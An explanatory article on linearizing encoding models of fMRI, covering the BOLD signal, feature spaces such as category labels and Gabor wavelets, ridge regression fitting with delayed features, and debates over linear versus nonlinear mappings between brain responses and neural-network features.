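# Linearizing encoding models of fMRI and their use for interpreting representations in brains and machine learning models

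## What is an encoding model of brain activity?

An encoding model of brain activity is a mathematical model that predicts how strongly a part of the brain will respond, given a description of what the person is seeing, hearing or doing. Researchers fit the model to recordings and then test its predictions on stimuli not used in the fitting. If the predictions are accurate, the description contains some information to which that part of the brain responds. Neuroscientists first built such models for single neurons in sensory areas. Most of the work discussed here applies them to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records from the whole living brain without surgery. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) lists photographs, films, music and spoken stories among the stimuli that researchers have modeled over the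 last two decades.

### What fMRI records

An MRI scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, uses a radio pulse to knock the hydrogen nuclei in the tissue out of alignment, and picks up the fading signal that follows. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, slightly distorts the magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen, which makes the nearby signal fade faster.

When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, they use more oxygen, which by itself would weaken the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal that fMRI measures. But blood flow increases more than oxygen consumption does. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, put the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. The active patch therefore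 ends up with less oxygen-depleted hemoglobin than before, and the signal goes up.

An fMRI scanner records a signal from each of many small blocks of tissue called voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A typical scan at 3 tesla, a common field strength in research, yields about 100,000 voxels, according to Dupré la Tour and colleagues. Each voxel contains several hundred thousand neurons, according to Soto and Ashby (2023) in *Encoding Models in Neuroimaging*. A voxel's response therefore combines the activity of many neurons, and it may hardly change if half of them become more active while the other half become less active.

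The blood response is also slow. Extra flow arrives about two seconds after the neurons become active, and the signal peaks at around four to six seconds. Koc and colleagues put its return to baseline at 12 to 20 seconds after the activity, while Soto and Ashby describe a decay that lasts 20 to 25 seconds. On either estimate, the signal at any moment of a film mixes responses to many earlier moments. This long made films difficult to use in fMRI, as Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues pointed out in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*. Modelers now account for the lag by predicting each measurement from what was on the screen over the preceding several seconds.

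The BOLD signal is also noisy. A task typically changes it by 0.6–0.8% of baseline, according to Koc and colleagues, and many other things change it by as much, including head movement and heartbeat. Breathing alters the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens blood vessels and changes the signal across the entire brain at once. In *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) also list thermal noise from the imaging itself and drifts in arousal, attention and memory. They define noise as any activity without a reliable link to the stimulus or task, so a person who starts thinking about lunch halfway through a clip adds noise, even though the thought involves real neural activity.

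BOLD and neural activity can also change in opposite directions. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured both BOLD and oxygen consumption, a closer marker of neural activity, in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction. In the main arithmetic comparison, this mismatch affected 66% of the voxels whose BOLD signal fell and 31% of those whose signal rose. The average rise still behaved as the textbook account predicts, and these percentages may not apply to people watching films. But an encoding model fitted to fMRI predicts BOLD, so using it to draw conclusions about neurons requires an extra inference, which looks less reliable for a drop in the signal than for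 a rise.

### Stimulus, feature and response

Our example throughout is an experiment from *A Continuous Semantic Space Describes the Representation of Thousands of Object and Action Categories* (Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2012), in which five people watched two hours of short, silent film clips in a scanner. The public release of the recordings, described in *Gallant Lab Natural Short Clips 3T fMRI Data* (Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2022), contains one measurement per voxel every two seconds. This gives 3,600 time points for fitting models and another 270 (nine minutes of film) for testing them.

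The stimulus is the film, and the response is the BOLD signal in one voxel at one time point. The description that links them consists of features, which are numbers computed from the stimulus. For instance, a feature might be 1 if a scene contains a dog and 0 if it does not. Huth and colleagues labeled the clips with 1,364 nouns and verbs from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds. They used the hierarchy to add 341 broader categories without further labeling, since a scene that contains a dog also contains a canine, for a total of 1,705 features.

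A set of features is a feature space, and each moment of film is one point in it. Many other feature spaces could describe the same clips. The public release includes one with 6,555 motion-energy features, which measure how much movement of a given kind occurs at each place on the screen, regardless of what is moving. Each feature space is in effect a hypothesis about what a voxel responds to. The category labels correspond to the hypothesis that the voxel responds to which things and actions are in view, and the motion-energy features to the hypothesis that it responds to movement.

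The encoding model gives each feature a weight and predicts a voxel's response to a scene by adding up the weights of all the categories in the scene. Huth and colleagues describe one voxel in the parahippocampal place area, a region already known for responding to scenes and buildings. Its weights were strongly positive for buildings, roads, vehicles and furniture, weakly positive for people and for hills and grassland, and slightly negative for birds and body parts. The model therefore predicts a large response to a street full of cars and a small one to a gull in an empty sky. Every voxel in every participant has its own 1,705 weights, but the features are the same for all of them. Turning pixels into features is the hard, nonlinear step. The next section explains what makes a feature space "linearizing".

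### Fitting the weights and scoring the predictions

Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured responses. Suppose we have four clips to fit, only two features, "building" and "person", and an invented voxel whose response counts as zero when neither is present. Regression gives "building" a weight of 0.9 and "person" a weight of 0.2. In the table below, the second column shows the responses these weights predict, and the third shows the measured responses.

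| The clip shows | Predicted response | Measured, clips used for fitting | Measured, new clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| a building | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| a person | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| both | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Two common scores are the correlation, r, and R². The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether predictions and measurements go up and down together. On the new clips it is 0.99. R² also accounts for the size of the errors. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the measurements from their mean. On the new clips that is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 0.75. A model that always predicted the mean would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. The two scores differ here because the predictions have the right pattern but vary too widely, which lowers R² but not r.

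R² is 0.96 on the four clips used for fitting but drops to 0.75 on new clips, because regression adjusts the weights to fit everything in the measurements, including noise that won't recur in new clips. This problem is worse with many features. If each of the 1,705 categories has a separate weight for each of five time delays, a voxel has 8,525 weights but only 3,600 measurements from which to estimate them. Plain regression can then reproduce the fitting data almost exactly and still predict nothing. Modelers reduce this problem by penalizing large weights (ridge regression), but the evidence that a model works is its accuracy on held-out film, which was not used for fitting.

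### The standard contrast as a small encoding model

Much fMRI research looks quite different from encoding modeling. For example, an experimenter shows people faces and houses and tests which voxels respond more to faces. The usual tool is the general linear model, which Koc and colleagues write as Y = Xβ + ε. Y is one voxel's signal over time, X is a table of what happened at each time point (adjusted for the slow blood-flow response), β is a list of weights, and ε is the leftover error.

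This is also an encoding model, with condition labels as its features. One column of X marks the times when a face was on the screen, and another marks the times when a house was. Suppose the voxel's average response is 1.0 to faces and 0.4 to houses. Ignoring complications of timing, those averages are the two weights, and the contrast "faces minus houses" is their difference, 0.6. The analysis then tests whether that difference is larger than noise would produce. Naselaris and colleagues point out that the fitted weights could also be used to predict the voxel's activity, although researchers in this tradition seldom do this. The predictions would be coarse, because the model would predict the same response of 1.0 to every face, whether in a passport photograph or in a crowd.

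The coarseness comes from the experiment as much as from the model. Faces and houses differ in outline, texture and other features as well as category, and two labels are not enough to separate the effects of these differences. Naselaris and colleagues argue that stimuli chosen to test one feature space make it difficult or impossible to test another on the same data. Natural scenes and films reduce this problem and may avoid it. The clips in the running example can be used to test a model based on categories and a rival based on motion, and both models have to predict the same responses.

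### Encoding and decoding

A decoding model predicts features of the stimulus from brain responses, the reverse of an encoding model. For example, it might use the activity of many voxels over the last few seconds to predict whether there was a building on the screen. In *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity*, Huth, Lee and colleagues (2016) used brain activity to predict which object and action categories were present in natural films. A linear decoding model has one weight per voxel for each feature, instead of the one weight per feature for each voxel in a linear encoding model. Machine learning researchers use decoding models on artificial networks and call them probes.

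The choice between encoding and decoding hardly matters for testing whether a brain area carries any information about a feature. If features predict the responses better than chance, then something about the features must be recoverable from the responses, and the reverse also holds. A decoder's output is a guess about the stimulus, so it can be compared with the person's own judgments to see whether the two are wrong on the same items. Naselaris and colleagues nonetheless favor starting with encoding models because they are easier to compare with each other. All encoding models of a voxel predict its response, so a model based on categories and a model based on edges can be scored on the same scale. A decoder of categories is scored by percentage correct and a decoder of edges by a correlation, and there is no obvious way to convert between the two.

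They also argue that only an encoding model can, in principle, give a complete description of a voxel's activity. Once a model explains all the variation that isn't noise, there is nothing left for another feature to explain. Decoding one set of features perfectly doesn't show whether many other sets could be decoded just as well. The argument is sound for prediction, but two different feature spaces can predict a voxel equally well, so a description that predicts completely need not be the only one.

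### Layers, units and activations

The same vocabulary applies to artificial neural networks, which are built from units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its input numbers, typically applies a simple fixed function to the result (such as one that replaces negative values with zero), and outputs a single number, its activation. Units that operate at the same stage form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. For a given picture or word, a layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations, a list called the layer's activation vector. The network's weights are learned during training. They are separate from the weights of an encoding model, which a researcher fits afterwards to describe what the units respond to.

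An encoding model of an artificial neural network predicts a unit's activation instead of a voxel's BOLD signal. Activations are far better measurements because software can read every one directly, without the delay of a blood-flow signal, and the same input to the same network normally gives the same values.

### What "represents" means here

When a feature predicts the response of a voxel or unit, researchers often write that the voxel or unit represents the feature. "Represents" can have stronger philosophical meanings, but here it means only that the response varies systematically with the feature. An encoding model that predicts held-out responses is evidence of such variation.

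The minimal criterion for saying that a brain area represents something is easy to meet. Dupré la Tour and colleagues refitted the category model to film data from one of the five participants and found that it predicted responses in high-level visual areas that specialize in things like faces and bodies, as expected. It also predicted responses in early visual areas and in areas sensitive to motion, probably because categories correlate with low-level properties in films (people and animals move, for example, and buildings don't). Those early areas therefore represent the categories in the minimal sense, but they may respond only to edges and motion, and the rest of the brain may not use the category information.

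## What does it mean to linearize?

A weighted sum of pixel brightnesses will badly predict the response of a voxel that responds to dogs. A dog can be black or white and can stand anywhere on the screen, so no pixel reliably gets brighter when one appears. A weighted sum of the category labels from the film experiment could predict the response well, perhaps with a large weight on "dog" and little weight on the other labels. The labels linearize the relation between film and response, which means they turn a complicated relation into one that a weighted sum can describe.

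### Three spaces and two maps

Naselaris and colleagues describe a linearizing encoding model as a sequence of three spaces. In the input space, each axis is the brightness of one pixel, so a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels is one point in a space with 250,000 axes. In the feature space, each axis is one feature. In the activity space, each axis is the response of one voxel, and a point is the pattern of responses across a brain area.

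A nonlinear function f maps a stimulus s from the input space to a point f(s) in the feature space. The researcher chooses f before fitting anything and uses the same f for every voxel. A weight matrix H then maps the feature space linearly to the activity space. H is the only part of the model that the researcher estimates from brain data. The feature space is "linearizing" if a linear map is enough to get from it to the activity space.

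The function f doesn't have to be a formula. In the film experiment, f was Huth and colleagues' labeling of the clips. No one could easily write down how a person gets from pixels to "dog", but the labeling still gives each moment of film a fixed list of numbers.

The model's prediction for the whole pattern of activity is

predicted r = Hᵀf(s)

H has one row per feature and one column per voxel. The T means that its rows and columns are swapped before the multiplication. For a single voxel, the product is the weighted sum from the previous section.

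Measured patterns differ from the prediction even if the model is perfect, because the same picture evokes a slightly different response each time. Many repetitions of one picture produce a cloud of points in the activity space, and the best a model can do is predict the center of the cloud. Naselaris and colleagues consider it generally safe to assume that the cloud is Gaussian:

p(r | f(s)) ∝ exp[ −½ (r − Hᵀf(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − Hᵀf(s)) ]

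Here r is the measured pattern and Σ is the noise covariance matrix, which describes how noisy each voxel is and which voxels have noise that goes up and down together, as happens when a change in breathing affects the whole brain. These properties determine the size and shape of the cloud. For one voxel with noise variance σ², the expression reduces to exp[−(measured − predicted)² / 2σ²]. This is largest when the squared error is smallest, so the Gaussian assumption justifies choosing weights by least squares. It also justifies averaging over repeated presentations of a test picture, since the average estimates the cloud's center.

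### Origins in the study of single neurons

The method is older than its use in fMRI. *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification* (Wu, David and Gallant, 2006) reviews system identification, in which neuroscientists record a neuron's responses to many stimuli and then estimate the function that maps any stimulus to a response. This approach treats describing a neuron as a regression problem, in which researchers have to decide in advance what kind of function to look for.

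The simplest choice is a weighted sum of the raw inputs, xᵀβ. It is easy to fit, but it can't capture the nonlinear behavior of neurons far from the sense organs. One remedy is to add a weight for every product of two inputs, which gives xᵀβ + xᵀBx. But a picture with 250,000 pixels has about 31 billion different products of two pixels, and no experiment could estimate a weight for each.

A linearized model, L(x)ᵀβ, avoids this problem. L is a fixed nonlinear transformation, often suggested by biophysics or earlier recordings, so only the weights β have to be estimated from the data. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to Aertsen and Johannesma's 1981 work on the early stages of hearing. Other researchers later applied it to central auditory areas and to primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing. Naselaris and colleagues describe the same model in different notation,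 with the BOLD signal in place of a neuron's activity. For neurons, the noise may need different treatment, because spike counts are whole numbers and a Poisson distribution can suit them better than a Gaussian.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the model with products can count as a linearized model whose features are the products. The formula is the same either way, so whether we call the model linear depends on what we count as its features.

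### A worked example

A grating is a pattern of light and dark stripes. Its contrast, c, is how much the light and dark stripes differ in brightness, and its phase is the position of the stripes. Shifting the phase by 180 degrees swaps light and dark. Suppose we show gratings at two contrasts and four phases, and a hypothetical voxel's response is c² at every phase.

We describe each grating by the outputs of two filters. Each filter is a fixed striped template. To compute its output, we multiply each pixel value in the picture by the template's value at that place and add up the products. The two templates are a quarter of a cycle apart, so their outputs are x1 = c·cos(phase) and x2 = c·sin(phase).

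| Contrast | Phase | x1 | x2 | x1² + x2² | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 270° | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0° | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 90° | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 180° | −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 270° | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Regression on x1 and x2 fails. Gratings at 0 and 180 degrees have opposite values of x1 but evoke the same response, so x1 has no linear relation to the response, and the same is true of x2. The best weights are zero, so the model predicts the mean response of 2.5 for every grating, and R² is 0. But x1 and x2 together determine the response. If we use the single feature x1² + x2² instead, a weight of 1 predicts all eight responses exactly, and R² is 1.

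This voxel is nonlinear in the filter outputs but linear in the sum of their squares. A voxel is therefore linear only relative to a particular set of features. Any response is linear in some feature, since we could use the response itself as the feature. Saying that a feature space linearizes a voxel is informative only because the researcher fixes f in advance and then tests the predictions on new stimuli.

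A slightly wrong feature can also look right. Suppose we used the square root of x1² + x2², which is the contrast c. With contrasts of 1 and 2, the formula 3c − 2 gives the correct responses, 1 and 4, so R² is again 1. If we add gratings with a contrast of 3, the true response is 9 but the formula predicts 7. Refitting the line to all three contrasts still gives an R² of 0.98, so we might not notice the error unless we plotted the fit.

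### Identifying photographs from brain activity

Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, applied the same principle to photographs. Their filters were Gabor wavelets, which are patches of stripes that fade out toward the edges. The wavelets came in eight orientations and up to six stripe widths. For each width, a grid of wavelets covered the picture, with more wavelets for finer stripes. Each wavelet was paired with another whose stripes were shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Kay and colleagues squared the two outputs of each pair, added them and took the square root. The result, which they call contrast energy, measures how much striped detail of a given width and orientation there is at a given place, regardless of phase. Using all six widths gives 10,920 of these features.

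The two participants were Naselaris and Kay themselves. Each spent five sessions in the scanner, looking at a small white square while gray-scale photographs flashed on and off for one second each, with three seconds of plain gray in between. The photographs showed animals, buildings, food, people, landscapes and textures, among other things. Each participant saw 1,750 photographs twice, for fitting the model, and another 120 photographs 13 times, for testing it. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each voxel in V1, V2 and V3, which are all early visual areas.

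They then tried to identify which test photograph a participant had seen. They used the fitted models to predict the activity pattern across 500 voxels for each candidate photograph, and chose the candidate whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured one. The models had not been fitted to responses to any of the candidates.

| Test | Naselaris | Kay | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 photographs, responses averaged over 13 viewings | 92% | 72% | 0.8% |
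| 120 photographs, a single viewing | 51% | 32% | 0.8% |
| 120 new photographs, about two months later | 82% | not tested | 0.8% |
| 12 new photographs, about 14 months later | 100% | not tested | 8% |

The participants' scores probably differ because Kay's data were noisier, since the estimated best possible score was also lower for Kay. Mistakes tended to involve photographs that looked alike. Kay and colleagues chose to use 500 voxels after seeing that this number gave the best identification. This may have raised the scores a little, but it can't explain a score of 92% when guessing would give less than 1%.

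Identification also remained accurate with more candidates, with Naselaris's score falling only from 92% to 82% when the number rose from 100 to 1,000. Kay and colleagues extrapolated that it would stay above 10% with up to 200 billion candidates, but that is eight orders of magnitude more than they tested, so the estimate deserves little weight.

This success depended partly on the model's use of stripe width and orientation. Early visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, so a model might identify photographs just from where they have contrast. Kay and colleagues tested this with a model that kept the location and size of the region to which each voxel responds but discarded stripe width and orientation. It performed much worse. By extrapolation, its accuracy would fall to 10% at about 126,000 candidates, compared with about 3 billion for the full model. Further comparisons showed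 that both properties helped and that stripe width helped more than orientation.

The wavelet features predicted responses poorly in higher visual areas such as V4. Naselaris and colleagues describe a later reanalysis of the same recordings that added a second model, based on the category of each scene. The category model predicted voxels well in higher areas, while the wavelet model did so in early areas, so a feature space that linearizes one part of the brain may not linearize another.

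### Why keep the last step linear?

One reason to use a linear mapping is convenience. Linear regression with squared error has no false minima, solutions that are better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Wu and colleagues note that fitting a neural network can get stuck in one. A flexible mapping also usually needs more data, and scanner time is expensive. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, agree that these practical reasons made linear mappings popular, but argue that larger datasets and faster computers have made those reasons much less pressing.

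Another reason is that the weights are readable. In a linear model, raising a feature by one unit changes the predicted response by that feature's weight, whatever the stimulus. In a flexible mapping, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so there may be no single number to report. But readable weights only help if the features themselves mean something. A weight on "dog" is easier to interpret than a weight on the 412th output of a deep network, which usually has no clear meaning. Ivanova and colleagues add that the penalty on large weights and correlations between features both make weights hard to interpret, even when the features have names.

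Naselaris and colleagues also use the retina to argue against relying on nonlinear classifiers, which are decoding models that sort patterns of activity into categories. Suppose we record from the retina while a person looks at pictures of faces and houses. Everything the person sees passes through the retina, so the recording contains the information needed to tell faces from houses, and a sufficiently flexible classifier could sort the pictures correctly. But it would be wrong to conclude that the retina represents faces and houses explicitly, because the brain needs several more stages of nonlinear processing to produce an explicit representation. The classifier would have done that processing itself. A linear classifier can do much less of it, so its success is better evidence that the categories were already separate in the recorded activity.

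Encoding models face a version of the same problem. Suppose a voxel responds to faces and we use raw pixels as features. Given enough data, a flexible mapping could learn to detect faces, and the pixels would then appear to predict the voxel as well as features designed to describe faces. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of comparing how well early and late layers of an image-processing network describe a brain area. A flexible mapping could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's and erase the difference we wanted to measure. They therefore agree that comparisons between feature spaces often benefit from a linear mapping.

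This is a good argument for limiting what the mapping can do, but it doesn't show that the limit should be linearity. The argument relies on the convention that information is "explicit" if a weighted sum can extract it. The linear representation hypothesis about artificial networks, discussed later, relies on a similar convention.

### Objections to relying on linearity

Ivanova and colleagues argue that linearity doesn't by itself make a model interpretable or biologically realistic. Some researchers defend linear decoding by arguing that neurons in the next brain area could compute a weighted sum, so whatever a linear decoder finds is available to the rest of the brain. This defense doesn't apply to encoding models, because they predict responses from features, while a downstream area would have to recover features from responses. It also fails for decoders that use activity from the whole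 brain, since no single area receives all of it. And real neurons probably read from relatively few inputs and combine them nonlinearly.

A linear decoder may also be accurate because it picks up patterns that no neuron uses. V1 contains columns of neurons that respond to particular orientations, but these columns are too fine for an ordinary voxel to separate. V1 also has coarser orientation biases across its map of the visual field. These biases are distinct from the activity in the columns, but they let a linear decoder identify the orientation of stripes from fMRI.

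BOLD depends nonlinearly on neural activity, and a model that ignores this may favor the wrong feature space. Features that happen to mimic blood flow could predict BOLD better than features that describe the neurons more accurately.

A linear mapping also isn't always simple. A weighted sum of 10,920 features has 10,920 adjustable weights, while a nonlinear curve may have only two or three parameters. Ivanova and colleagues propose measuring a mapping's complexity directly, for example by its number of free parameters, the length of its shortest description, or the amount of data it needs to reach a given accuracy. All of these measures have drawbacks. Counting parameters, for instance, gives the same complexity for a mapping that uses three features as for one that uses 500, if both were fitted from the same set of candidate features.

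How much to restrict the mapping also depends on the question. A linear mapping makes sense if we want to compare feature spaces or interpret individual weights. Accuracy on new data matters more than linearity if we only want to know whether an area carries any information about a feature, or if we want to simulate the brain well enough to try experiments on a computer before running them on people.

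### What nonlinear mappings have gained

Vu, Ravikumar and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and Decoding V1 fMRI Responses to Natural Images*, examined how a fixed transformation can worsen a model's fit. They refitted the wavelet model to 1,331 V1 voxels from one participant in the experiment by Kay and colleagues, then plotted its errors against its predictions. The errors followed a curve in almost every voxel, which suggests that the square root was not the right transformation. Vu and colleagues then estimated a separate curve from the data for each feature in each voxel and summed the curves' outputs.

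The new model raised predictive R², the squared correlation between prediction and measurement, by a median of 26.4% in voxels where both models scored above 0.1. Replacing the square root with a fixed logarithmic transformation raised it by only 5.5%. The error rate for identifying a photograph among 11,500 candidates fell from about 40% with either fixed transformation to about 28% with the learned curves.

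The curves also changed what the model implied about individual voxels. For one voxel, R² rose from 0.26 to 0.57, and the model used 53 features instead of the square-root model's 7. The voxel now appeared to respond to a larger region of the picture, and its response leveled off at high contrast, closer to what earlier experiments had measured directly. Vu and colleagues chose this voxel because the models differed so much on it, so it is an extreme case. The seven-feature model was easier to interpret, but it described the voxel too narrowly.

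The result is mostly compatible with linearizing models. Once we have the curves, we can treat their outputs as new features, and the prediction is again a simple sum. Vu and colleagues gave up the rule that f is fixed in advance and the same for every voxel. They also note that the nonlinearity could come from neurons or from blood flow, and we can't determine which from the fit.

Better features can also improve predictions. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) improved their predictions of voxel responses to photographs by using features that an algorithm had learned from the statistics of unlabeled images. With good enough features, a nonlinear mapping may predict little better than a linear one.

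*Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared linear and nonlinear mappings from the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to four people's fMRI responses to photographs. The study used 8,000 pictures per person for fitting and 1,000 for the final test. The nonlinear mapping was a four-layer network, and the linear one was the same network without the step that replaces negative values with zero. In the one participant presented in detail, both mappings came close to the best possible accuracy in many voxels, and maps of their accuracy across the brain looked very similar. Gao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's features already contain most of the nonlinear processing that the prediction requires.

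*LinBridge* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, also used CLIP features but found a clear advantage for the nonlinear mapping. Its nonlinear mapping significantly predicted 24,490 voxels, compared with 16,084 for the linear one. It used a different version of CLIP and a two-layer mapping, and it reports results for a different participant, so it isn't clear what accounts for the change. The gain from a nonlinear mapping seems to depend heavily on such details.

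Similar accuracy doesn't show that the voxels respond linearly, so the 2025 paper also measures the nonlinearity of the fitted mapping directly. For each picture, it computes the Jacobian, a table of slopes that give how much each predicted response would change if each feature changed slightly. In a linear mapping, the slopes are the same for every picture. The paper's measure, called JNE, is the standard deviation, across pictures, of the distance between each picture's slopes and the average slopes. By this measure, nonlinearity increases from V1 to higher visual areas.

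A nonlinear mapping can also have a JNE of zero. For example, if the predicted response is the absolute value of a single feature, and the feature is positive for half the pictures and negative for the other half, the slopes are +1 and −1 and their average is 0. Every slope is at a distance of 1 from the average, so the distances don't vary and JNE is 0. Exactly equal distances are unlikely with the 768 features in the paper. JNE also doubles if every predicted response doubles, so two voxels whose responses differ only in scale can get different scores.

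Even a perfect measure of this kind would describe only the relation between voxels and CLIP's features. V1 is comparatively linear by this measure, but the wavelet model assumes that V1 has phase-invariant responses, which are strongly nonlinear in pixel brightness.

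## How is an encoding model fitted and tested?

Dupré la Tour and colleagues divide an encoding study into seven parts: designing the experiment, collecting the data, preprocessing them, extracting features, fitting the model, evaluating it and interpreting it. Their tutorial works through the last four with the public film-clip recordings. A longer guide from the same group, *Encoding models in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Gallant Lab, 2025), covers the whole framework. Most of the settings below come from Gallant Lab's *Setup Google Colab*, a single notebook that runs the tutorial's code on data from one of the five participants.

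### Film for fitting and film for testing

To estimate weights for 1,705 categories, researchers need clips that show many things in many combinations, so each participant watched two hours of training clips, divided into 12 ten-minute runs. Testing the predictions requires responses with little noise, so each participant also watched the same nine-minute test film ten times. Averaging the ten recordings keeps the response that the film evokes every time and cuts the noise variance to a tenth, if the noise is independent between viewings. Each participant therefore spent 90 minutes in the scanner for nine minutes of test data. The training and test scans together took three sessions on separate days, according to Gallant Lab's *Shortclips tutorial*.

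The test film gives a fair test of the model only if researchers don't use it to build the model. If they try ten feature spaces and report the one with the best test score, its lead over the others is partly luck, and its score will probably drop when they record responses to another film.

Before fitting, researchers correct the recordings for head movement and remove slow drifts from each run. Dupré la Tour and colleagues also keep each participant's data in their own brain space and avoid unnecessary smoothing, which mixes the signals of neighboring voxels. Broad patches of voxels with almost identical weights in a map are a sign of too much smoothing.

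### From film to a table of numbers

Feature extraction turns the film into a table, X, with one row per scan and one column per feature. The category labels are easy to put in this form because people labeled the film by hand in two-second blocks, one per scan. The motion-energy features come from filters similar to the Gabor wavelets described earlier, but with moving stripes. Computing them takes a few hours, so the public release includes them precomputed.

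The table is easy to misalign with the recordings. If the labels run 20 seconds ahead of the scans, the model will predict poorly everywhere, even in visual areas whose responses to the film repeat reliably.

Compressing a feature space can also discard information needed to predict brain responses. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took visual features from an early layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The layer applies 64 filters at each of 27 × 27 positions, which gives 46,656 numbers per frame. They first averaged each filter's output over the whole frame, which left 64 numbers. These explained little variance in visual regions, where responses depend on which part of the picture contains an edge. Keeping all the positions and compressing them to 128 numbers improved the predictions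 substantially. If they had tested only the first version, they might have concluded that visual regions don't respond to such features.

The next step is to standardize the features. Gallant Lab subtracts each feature's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, because dividing would make ridge regression penalize rare labels less than common ones. A label present in half of the scans has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one present in 1% of them has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing would therefore double the first and multiply the second by ten. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The effective penalty on the rare label would be about 25 times weaker than on the common one, even though only 36 of the 3,600 training scans contain the rare label.

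Dividing makes more sense when features have unrelated units. Huang and colleagues did this for a set of features that included the number of people on screen and ratings of how pleasant a scene was. In either case, the test features should be scaled with the same numbers as the training features, computed from the training data alone. Otherwise, the predictions often have roughly the right shape but the wrong size, so the correlation is high but R² is low.

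### Delayed copies of each feature

The blood response is slow, so the Gallant Lab gives the model four copies of every feature, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The row for the scan taken 30 seconds into the film contains the labels from 28, 26, 24 and 22 seconds. The table now has 1,705 × 4 = 6,820 columns, each with its own weight.

Suppose a dog appears only in the block of film at 10 seconds, and an invented voxel has weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the four copies of "dog".

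| Scan at | Dog 2 s earlier | Dog 4 s earlier | Dog 6 s earlier | Dog 8 s earlier | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 14 s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 18 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The four weights describe how the voxel responds over time to a brief appearance of a dog. Engineers call this a finite impulse response model. It allows the timing to differ between voxels and between features, but it has four times as many weights.

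The usual alternative is to assume one standard response shape for every voxel and fit a single weight per feature. Nunez-Elizalde (2018), in *Using multiple high-dimensional feature spaces to model brain activity*, criticizes both approaches, because the standard shape doesn't account for differences between voxels, and fitting free weights makes no use of what is already known about how blood flow responds. Nunez-Elizalde instead proposes using a penalty that favors plausible shapes without forcing them.

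In the tutorial, a model with delays was more accurate than one without them. Using too few delays is a mistake, which researchers can recognize by weights that are still large at the longest delay. Another mistake is to stack the runs into one long table before making the delayed copies of the features. The first four rows of each later run then contain features from the end of the previous run, which makes the predictions inaccurate for the first eight seconds.

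### Ridge regression

Let y be the list of one voxel's responses and w its list of weights. Ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xw‖². Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

minimize ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The solution, which Gallant Lab's *Understand ridge regression and hyperparameter selection* explains with plots of small examples, is

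w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

With a single feature, XᵀX is the sum of the feature's squared values, and Xᵀy is the sum of each feature value times the corresponding response. If XᵀX = 100 and Xᵀy = 50, the weight is 50/100 = 0.5 without a penalty and 50/(100 + 100) = 0.25 with a penalty of 100.

The smaller weight fits the training data worse, but its benefit is clearest when features are correlated. The WordNet hierarchy produces many correlated features, such as "dog" and "canine", since nearly all canines in films are dogs. Suppose each of these two features has a sum of squares of 100, and the sum of their products is 99. The table shows the weights for two almost identical sets of measurements.

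| Xᵀy for "dog" and "canine" | Weights without a penalty | Weights with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 0.17 and 0.16 |
| 49 and 50 | −0.25 and 0.75 | 0.16 and 0.17 |

Without a penalty, a tiny change in the measurements reverses the conclusion about which label excites the voxel and which suppresses it. This happens because the data constrain the sum of the two weights but barely constrain their difference. Regression divides by the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which are 199 for the sum and 1 for the difference, so it doesn't reduce the noise in the difference. The penalty raises the eigenvalues to 299 and 101, which shrinks that noise about a hundredfold.

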